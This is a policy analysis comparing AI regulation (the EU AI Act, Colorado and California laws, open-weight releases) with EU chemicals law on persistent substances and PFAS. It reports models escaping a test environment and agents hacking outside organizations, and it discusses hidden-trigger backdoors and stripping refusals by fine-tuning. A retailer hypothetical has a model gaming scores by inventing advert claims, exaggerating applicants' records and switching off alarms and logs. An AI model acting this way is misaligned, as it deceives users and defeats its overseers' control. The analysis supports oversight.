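After classification, the scheme becomes more clearly risk-based. The provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and it may release a hazardous model if safeguards make the risk acceptable. But a provider may still judge a risk acceptable mainly because its model hasn't reached a dangerous tier of capability. That judgment is about hazard and takes little account of how many people will use the model.

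"Hazard-triggered assessment" is a fair description of the compute route, but only a partial description of the systemic-risk rules as a whole. Under REACH the tests come first, whereas under the AI Act a large enough training run triggers the assessment, and tests for dangerous abilities come afterwards. Because the size of the training run is only a proxy for hazard, "*presumed* hazard" would be more exact.

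The AI Act presumes that the hazard comes from a model's capability, not from misalignment. One advantage is that officials can require a developer to examine a model without first proving that it is misaligned. Experiments on models trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears suggest that such proof would often be hard to get. The disadvantage is that the rules do little about a badly misaligned model that is neither large nor widely used.

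### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU code of practice had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. For signatories, the Commission promised to focus on whether they follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable. Much therefore depends on the Code's looser provisions, such as the freedom to choose one's own safety margin.

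### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers.

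The evaluation unit is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The history of Red No. 3 shows that a legal trigger does little until an agency acts on it, and evaluating a frontier model probably takes more specialist effort than reviewing the two rat studies in that case.

The rules soon faced their first test, when OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Code requires signatories to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, so it matters whether this duty covers models that are being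 tested.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told journalists that providers should get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. A recall would restrict the whole model, which is much closer to a ban than anything in Article 55, but the Commission presents it as a last resort after assessment and mitigation.

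Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing.

The text partly supports each side. Article 3 excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, which seems to describe a model in a test environment. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development, and Recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also extends the duties to some models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service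 for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The Commission's case is probably strongest if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale, because the Code treats different versions as the same model for most purposes. The exclusion in Article 3 is a more serious obstacle if the model is entirely new and nobody outside the company has used it.

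## Persistent chemicals and open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The European Commission can order a company to recall such a model, but the order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Similarly, some chemicals remain in the environment for decades after a factory stops releasing them, and EU chemicals law treats them as a special class.

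### Substances that stay and build up

The EU's REACH law singles out two overlapping groups of chemicals. PBT substances are persistent (they break down slowly), bioaccumulative (they build up in living things) and toxic. vPvB substances are very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and a chemical can belong to this group without proof that it is toxic.

The measure of persistence is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the substance to break down. *Annex XIII Criteria for the Identification of Persistent, Bioaccumulative and Toxic Substances* (2011) gives the limits, and exceeding any one of them is enough:

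| Where the substance is | Persistent if the half-life exceeds | Very persistent if the half-life exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sea water | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fresh or estuarine water | 40 days | 60 days |
| Marine sediment | 180 days | 180 days |
| Fresh or estuarine sediment | 120 days | 180 days |
| Soil | 120 days | 180 days |

To measure bioaccumulation, assessors divide a substance's concentration in fish or other aquatic species by its concentration in the surrounding water. The result must exceed 2,000 for a PBT substance and 5,000 for a vPvB one. A substance can meet the toxicity criterion by harming aquatic life in the long term at concentrations below 0.01 milligrams per litre, or by its hazard classification, for example as a known or presumed carcinogen.

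The usual method of comparing exposure with a safe dose doesn't work well for persistent chemicals. According to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2017), nobody can estimate their long-term effects or long-term exposure reliably enough. Mistakes are also slow to reverse. Suppose a factory releases 100 kilograms of a chemical into a lake once a year for ten years. If the half-life is 180 days, the lake holds about 130 kilograms just after the tenth release and almost nothing ten years later. If the half-life is 20 years, it holds about 860 kilograms just after the tenth release and still has about 610 ten years later. If scientists then discovered that anything above 300 kilograms was dangerous, the lake would not be safe until about 30 years after the last release.

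Once a substance meets the PBT or vPvB criteria, REACH therefore requires the company to estimate how much of it escapes, and by what routes, and to minimize those emissions over the substance's whole life, rather than find a safe level. Some of these substances also need official authorization. To get it, the company must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists, whereas for most other substances that need authorization, it can show instead that it controls the risk adequately.

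This is stricter than hazard-triggered assessment, but it isn't a ban. It also complicates the distinction between hazard and exposure. Persistence, like toxicity, is a property of the molecule, but it matters because it prolongs exposure. REACH requires companies to minimize emissions of a vPvB substance even though it might turn out to be harmless, because evidence of harm could come decades too late to be of much use.

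### The proposed restriction on PFAS

PFAS, or "forever chemicals", are a large family of synthetic chemicals with very stable bonds between carbon and fluorine. They repel water, grease and dirt, and companies use them in rain jackets, non-stick pans, firefighting foam and computer chips. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of known PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. Studies have linked exposure to cancer, reduced fertility and weaker responses to some vaccines, but data on most individual PFAS are missing.

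The auditors found that restricting a single PFAS in the EU takes five years on average, and that manufacturers often replace the restricted chemical with another PFAS. Bisphenol S replaced bisphenol A in the same way. In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting the whole PFAS family at once. *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026) describes a proposal that covers manufacture, sale and every use.

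ECHA's risk committee backed an EU-wide restriction on PFAS in March 2026. It treats PFAS as substances without a threshold, so any release counts as potentially harmful, according to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026). The agency's socio-economic committee favoured a ban with exceptions for particular uses. Its draft opinion also recommended temporary exceptions for eight sectors it had not assessed in detail, including printing, machinery and military equipment. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that the committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026.

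The restriction is not yet law. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027. The Commission must draft it and member states must then vote on it before the European Parliament and the Council can examine it.

A group rule solves the problem of substitution, but this one has been slow. The formal evaluation alone took almost five and a half years, a little longer than the average for restricting a single chemical. The auditors note that nobody has begun a new EU procedure against an individual PFAS since the proposal, though some countries have passed stricter rules. Still, if the restriction passes, it will cover thousands of chemicals, which is far better than spending about five years on each.

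### Releasing a model's weights

A company that sells access to a model through its servers keeps some control after release. It can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, it has no such control over copies on other people's computers. It can take down its download page and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same. That would deter casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep using it and pass it on.

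Publishing the weights also removes many of the safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous commands is part of the AI system, not of the model, so people who download the weights can run them without it. A model's trained refusals of harmful requests are part of the weights, but users can often remove them with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned as a side effect of fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals is training for that change directly.

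Irreversibility also matters for unintended misalignment. Suppose a developer learns a year after release that its model inserts security holes whenever a prompt contains a certain cue. The developer can replace the model the same day if it runs only on the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but some users will never see them, and others will be running modified copies under different names.

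The PBT rules require assessors to consider what a substance breaks down into, as well as the substance itself. An assessment of an open-weight model should similarly cover the versions that other people could easily make from it, including versions that no longer refuse harmful requests.

### How far the comparison holds

A PFAS molecule in groundwater can do the same damage 30 years from now as it does today. A model's weights last just as long if someone keeps a copy, but most people stop using a model when a better one comes out. Exposure to an old model may therefore fall quickly even though no one has deleted it.

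This is less reassuring for deliberate misuse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could help just as much after better models came out. Whether it became less dangerous would depend on how fast defences improved. Companies can fix the software flaws that an old model can exploit, so its usefulness to hackers may fade within a few years. Vaccines and disease surveillance usually improve more slowly. New tools can also make an old model more capable than it was at release.

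Unlike a pollutant, a model also needs hardware to do harm. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes of memory before it processes any input. Users can compress it to about a quarter of that, usually with some loss of quality, but 50 gigabytes is still too much for most laptops. This limits who can run the largest models, but it doesn't exclude a well-funded criminal group or anyone who can rent a server, and the limit weakens as hardware improves.

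The comparison is least fair when it comes to benefits. PFAS are useful in a medical device or a computer chip but not once they reach a river, whereas copies of a model can stay useful for as long as people run them. A hospital can use an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine and retrain one, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with the 12 open-weight models in their study of emergent misalignment. Permanence is even an advantage for these users, because the developer can't take the model away or change it without warning.

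A duty to minimize releases would therefore make much less sense for models than for PBT substances. But the reason for assessing PBT substances early also applies to models. A developer who releases weights has one chance to find a serious problem before losing control of the model, so the assessment should be more thorough than for a model the developer can withdraw.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

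OpenAI made this kind of assessment before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a skilled adversary. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

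The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards, in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

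In toxicology terms, this is a hazard assessment. It estimates what the model could do under the worst conditions, not how many people would try to misuse it or how often they would succeed. That is sensible for open weights because the developer can't control the conditions after release. Testing the finished model with its refusals intact would have measured safeguards that an attacker could remove.

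An open model with slightly lower capabilities than o3 could still pose a greater risk, because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor them. The finding that o3 itself was below the "High" level is more reassuring than the comparison between the two models, because it doesn't depend on who controls access. But OpenAI set that level itself, much as providers set their own limits under the EU's Code of Practice, and it also wanted to release the open model.

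The worst-case estimate also depends on the methods available in 2025. If someone later finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities, the estimate will have been too low, and OpenAI won't be able to withdraw the weights. This is a good reason to use a wider safety margin for open weights than for closed ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Another approach is to make the model less hazardous before anyone can download it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model never trained on material about a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one trained not to discuss it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data.

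The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous material than unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Existing safeguards that developers add after the main training run had usually failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

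Filtering a model's training data is comparable to redesigning a chemical product to remove a toxic ingredient. Unlike a warning label or a pair of gloves, this protection doesn't depend on what the buyer does. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still understand and use dangerous information when a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. Filtering therefore doesn't replace other safeguards.

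Larger models might also work out missing facts from related science. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer some evidence against this. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered out words or parts of words instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better as the models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Even this model was far smaller than leading commercial ones, so the trend may not continue.

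Filtering training data suits biology better than some other fields, because much of the danger lies in specialist facts that most users never need. Hacking relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to remove them would also make the model bad at programming. Filtering is also a less obvious remedy for misalignment. OpenAI's researchers traced one form of it to characters that models learn from human writing in general, and a developer can't remove every villain from the training data without also removing most fiction and much history.

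### What one release adds

Critics of restrictions on open weights argue that a hazard assessment is incomplete unless it compares the model with what people can already use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for assessing the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds to that from closed models, web searches and other existing technology. If a model only repeats what is in a library book, withholding the model prevents very little harm.

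The framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst identifies a specific threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of these steps and that there was often too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

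The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce and which are hard to defend against. These judgments concern the models of early 2024, and the one about software flaws may no longer hold.

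The usual reply is that small additions accumulate. If each new open-weight model increases the number of people who could carry out some attack by 5% over the previous one, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. After ten releases, however, the number has risen by 63%, even though no developer's decision looked reckless. An assessor who clears each use of a solvent separately can similarly overlook the combined exposure.

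Withdrawing closed models can lower the level of existing risk, but an open release can't be undone, and each one raises the baseline against which the next model is compared. OpenAI found that gpt-oss only slightly extended what other open-weight models could do in biology. That finding is reasonable evidence about that release, but much weaker evidence that a series of such releases would be safe.

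Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless have a good point about individual decisions. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, blocking the next one denies its users some benefit and protects almost nobody. A regulator could use marginal risk to judge a single release, and also set a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities that stays the same as new models come out. OpenAI's study made both kinds of comparison. The five countries behind the PFAS proposal faced the same problem of accumulation and sought to regulate the whole family.

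### The open-source exemption in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats most open models more leniently than closed ones. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, study, modify and share the model, including for commercial purposes.

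The exemption makes sense because publication already supplies much of the information those two duties are meant to provide. The other two duties remain because the weights reveal little about what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must test for dangerous capabilities and reduce serious risks. Publishing the weights fulfills neither duty and may make the second harder to meet. Recital 112 adds that early notification is especially important when a provider plans an open-source release, since measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out afterwards. The reasoning is close to that behind the PBT rules, though the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate risks, not to keep releases to a minimum.

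The Act is less strict below the systemic-risk threshold. The provider of an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP normally has lighter duties than the provider of a closed model trained with the same compute, even though the open-weight model can't be recalled. A legislator concerned mainly with persistence might instead set a lower threshold for open weights. That would catch some dangerous models earlier, but it would also impose compliance costs on small developers and university groups, whose models are mostly harmless.

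Another gap concerns people who modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer is therefore often the only party with duties under the model rules, and it must fulfil most of them before publishing the weights.

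## Rules that attach to uses: the EU high-risk list and Colorado

A company that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model usually has no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but it may have duties under another part of the AI Act. If it turns the model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool is normally "high-risk", whichever model it contains. The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's narrower law are both use-based regimes, meaning that the duties they impose depend on what people use an AI system for.

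### How the AI Act classifies a system

Under Article 6, a system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment before it goes on sale.

The second is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The examples below come from Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026.

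| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognizing people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the water or electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a school |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services | Scoring people's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is |
| Migration | Helping officials examine asylum claims |
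| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge interpret the law |

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission describes as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the provider's documents. A program for summarizing meeting notes isn't high-risk just because it could also summarize CVs. A customer who repurposes it to screen applicants generally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must normally help that customer comply, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes an exception for providers that expressly ruled out such a change.

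A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence them without proper human review.
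- It does preparatory work for an assessment in a listed area.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their performance at work. A program that scores each job applicant's suitability therefore could not qualify, although one that files job applications by job title could.

The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must register the system and document its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn that leaving such judgments to companies invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks whatever method gives the answer it wants. For instance, it could collect very little data on its tool, find no harm in that data, and put the probability of harm at zero.

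### Duties and dates

According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the main duties for high-risk systems include risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the draft law, suggests that the probability of harm depends partly on people's exposure to a hazard and on their chances of avoiding the harm. A provider that follows this advice has to consider at this stage how often people will encounter a fault in its system, even though the classification didn't depend on exposure.

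The duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the national authorities.

Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore start selling an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements.

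### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed its first law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, in May 2024. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), legislators modelled it on the EU's approach but took a narrower view of the risks. The law covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the fields covered as employment, housing, health care, insurance, education, lending, legal services and essential government services. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments.

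Colorado's original law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed it from February to June 2026, amid industry criticism and a federal legal challenge. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

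Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer. It drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a tool contributes to a decision against someone, an employer must describe the tool's role within 30 days, CFO Dive reports.

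The 2024 law would have made companies look for one kind of hazard, discrimination, before it hurt anyone. The 2026 law relies more on the people affected, who learn that software influenced a decision and can then contest it. This helps someone with good reason to suspect an unfair rejection, but it is much less likely to reveal a fault that isn't visible in any single case.

### One model in three jobs

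Suppose a shoe retailer with shops in Ireland and Colorado licenses one general-purpose model for three jobs. Like the later o3 checkpoints, the model tends to do whatever it predicts will earn a high score, even when its user wants something else. The table shows the duties that arise once both regimes apply.

| Job | EU rules on uses | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting shoe adverts | Transparency duties only | None |
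| Ranking job applicants | The full set of high-risk duties | Disclosure and record-keeping |
| Maintaining the company's servers as an agent | No high-risk duties | None |

The marketing team tells the model that the team will judge adverts by clicks, and the model invents a claim that one shoe prevents knee injuries. The AI Act's transparency rules require providers to mark AI-generated content, and have applied since August 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A marked advert can still be false, but this matters little because ordinary consumer law already forbids misleading adverts. If the model also chose who saw a job advert, the use would be on the high-risk list.

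The personnel department has the model rank applicants and write a summary of each. The model's instructions mention that the company judges it by how often managers hire its first choice. The model exaggerates the first choice's experience, and a better applicant doesn't get the job.

The EU's duties give the provider a fair chance of catching these errors. The Digital Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, and a tester who compared the summaries with the CVs would soon find the exaggerations. Human oversight would help less, because a busy manager may read only the summary. In Colorado, a notice would tell the rejected applicant that a tool had ranked the candidates, but it wouldn't mention the exaggeration because the retailer wouldn't know about it.

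The technical team gives the model an administrator's password for a shoe retailer's servers and counts how many faults it fixes. The model hides some faults by switching off the alarms that report them. Annex III, the EU high-risk list, includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the retailer's servers almost certainly don't qualify. Colorado's law doesn't apply either, because the model makes no decisions about consumers.

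The unregulated agent has far more affordances than the regulated ranking tool, and it could also undermine the tool's compliance. The AI Act requires the tool to keep a log. If the log keeps filling a disk, the agent may turn it off to fix the fault. The tool's provider might have protected the log against this, but the high-risk rules don't require anyone to examine the agent.

The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise. The EU's systemic-risk rules may still require the model's developer to look for misalignment. Colorado's law has no equivalent, and it limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Under that law, a developer who sold the model only for writing adverts would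 have little reason to check how it ranks people.

### A listed use is a category

Officials can apply a use-based rule without measuring any risk, because a listed use is a category. Such a rule may sound risk-based, since a product's use determines who comes into contact with it, but a tool that ranks 30 applicants a year is in the same class as one that ranks 300,000. EPA, by contrast, estimated people's exposure in each use of methylene chloride before judging that use.

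Exposure can affect what goes on the list. When deciding whether to add a use, the Commission must consider how widely people use such systems, how many people could suffer harm, how reversible bad outcomes are, and how large the benefits are. Once a use is on the list, the number of people affected doesn't change the classification. Risk matters again under the exception in Article 6, but a system that profiles people can't qualify, even if evidence shows it is harmless.

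Gasiola and colleagues call this approach "severity-first". EU legislators picked out uses in which a mistake could seriously harm someone's rights, and mostly left probability for later. They chose these uses in the abstract, and the EU has never published a specific method for calculating the risk.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, criticize the result as static. Writing about a 2023 draft of the Act, they propose judging real scenarios with a framework from climate science, which has four parts:

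- Hazard includes biased data and coding mistakes.
- Exposure is what lies within the hazard's reach. For AI this includes rights and values as well as people and property, so the term is broader than in toxicology.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes people more likely to suffer, such as poverty, age or a lack of oversight.
- Response is the set of existing measures that reduce the harm, such as data protection law.

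Suppose a ranking tool wrongly rejects 2% of applicants because they took time off to care for a relative. A shop with 30 applicants a year uses it, but the manager reads every application and corrects half of the mistakes. An agency uses it to filter 300,000 applicants a year, and nobody reads the applications it rejects. The shop wrongly rejects about one person every three years, while the agency wrongly rejects 6,000 people a year. The hazard is the same in both cases, but exposure and response are very different. If the agency's applicants are also mostly long-term unemployed, they are more vulnerable to each mistake.

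Novelli and colleagues would let the same system fall into different risk categories in different scenarios. They also want assessors to consider how risk factors interact. For example, unrepresentative data does more damage in a model that fits its training examples too closely, and an uninterpretable model may also be hard to predict and control. As a second step, assessors would weigh the protection a category offers against the rights and interests it restricts. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) reports the related criticism that classifying systems by intended use may settle the balance between competing rights in advance.

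The criticism is fair, but a fixed list has advantages. A company can tell from the list whether its tool is probably covered, and it can't escape coverage by producing a low estimate of exposure. If every classification depended on a scenario, each company would write its own, which is where Gasiola and colleagues expect risk hacking. Novelli and colleagues themselves think it would be more feasible to use their method to contest a classification or manage risk inside a company than to replace the Act's categories. The list would then trigger the assessment, and the scenario would determine which safeguards the system needs.

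### The case for regulating uses

The best argument for use-based rules is that context often decides whether an AI system does harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, which nobody could have discovered by examining the software alone. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to context when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on large models, in 2024.

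Officials who already oversee a field also know what to look for. An employment regulator knows how hiring discrimination works and can ask for the right records, whereas an expert on language models may not. The EU moved further toward oversight by field in July 2026, when it transferred most of the rules for AI in machinery from the AI Act to its machinery law. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to that law by August 2028. If they are as strict as the old ones, the change will avoid having two sets of officials check the same machine without reducing protection.

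Rules on uses also leave general tools available. The shoe retailer can draft adverts without a conformity assessment, and a small charity can use the same model to translate leaflets. Restricting the model would affect all of these users, even though the danger may arise in only one use. Novelli and colleagues add that regulators should count the risks that regulation itself creates, including the risks of whatever people use instead. If a hospital loses a diagnostic tool that sometimes errs, its patients may have to rely on overworked doctors who make more mistakes.

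Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly for defences outside the model in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay that announces a research organization, STABL. They describe AI as a transformative technology whose effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on aligning every model or restricting who can get one. They regard alignment as only one part of managing AI risk and resilience as the most neglected part.

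Resilience means that a society or organization can withstand and recover from a failure. The retailer could keep backups that the agent can't alter, give it a password that works on only one server, and send alarms to a person as well. These measures would limit the damage whether the cause was a misaligned model, a hacker or a careless employee. In Novelli and colleagues' terms, they reduce vulnerability and strengthen the response. The retailer also wouldn't have to find out whether the model was misaligned, which is a big advantage when the misalignment may appear only with a particular cue.

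This is a strong argument for resilience but a weaker one for regulating only uses, because the retailer could take all of these precautions under a law that also required the developer to test the model. Use-based rules can also block useful tools. Kapoor and colleagues complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and about bans on legal advice from AI, both of which concern particular uses.

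### Harms before deployment and across many uses

The EU's high-risk duties apply to systems that a provider puts on the market or into service, so they do little about harm from a model that its developer is still training or testing. When two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, no company was using them for a listed purpose such as ranking applicants or scoring borrowers. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, which supports the argument for resilience. But OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the break-in, and the high-risk rules did not require it to.

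The same weakness in a model can also cause harm across many uses without standing out in any of them. Suppose 2,000 companies use one model for different jobs, each for 1,000 tasks a month, and the model causes serious harm in one task in a million. Each company should expect an incident about once every 83 years and could honestly call the risk negligible. Together, the companies carry out 2 million tasks a month and should expect about two incidents.

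Gasiola and colleagues show that the risk estimate depends on whether the assessor considers a single interaction or everyone's interactions over a year. A use-based regime encourages the narrower estimate because each provider looks only at its own system. A single authority could detect a pattern across systems if it collected all incident reports and knew which model each company used, but the high-risk rules don't require companies with unlisted uses to report anything.

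Testing 2,000 systems separately is also wasteful when the fault lies in the model. Most of the 2,000 companies have no access to the training data, which is often the best clue to what triggers misalignment. The developer has that data and could look for the fault once for all of them. The companies would still need to test their own systems, since the developer can't foresee every combination of tools and instructions.

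A legislator could try to close these gaps by adding uses to the list, such as running an agent with an administrator's password. In the EU that would probably take a new law, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas.

The AI Act already contains a rule that goes beyond intended uses. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that providers design for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. According to the Digital Omnibus, the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities. The second part of the ban therefore depends on what a system does with its safeguards in place, whatever its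 provider says it is for.

Legislators could write a similar rule for agents that repeatedly exceed their permissions. It would cover the retailer's agent without anyone having to list server maintenance. But if it followed the existing ban's wording, it would apply only once someone sold the agent or put it to use, so it might not cover a model that escaped during testing.

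## California's choice between models and uses

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers before they began to train their largest models, and so before those models had any users. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because its requirements didn't depend on where companies would use the models. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. Both the bill and the law select models by training compute, so the veto didn't lead California to regulate by use.

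### What SB 1047 would have required

At first, SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would also have become the developer of a covered model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

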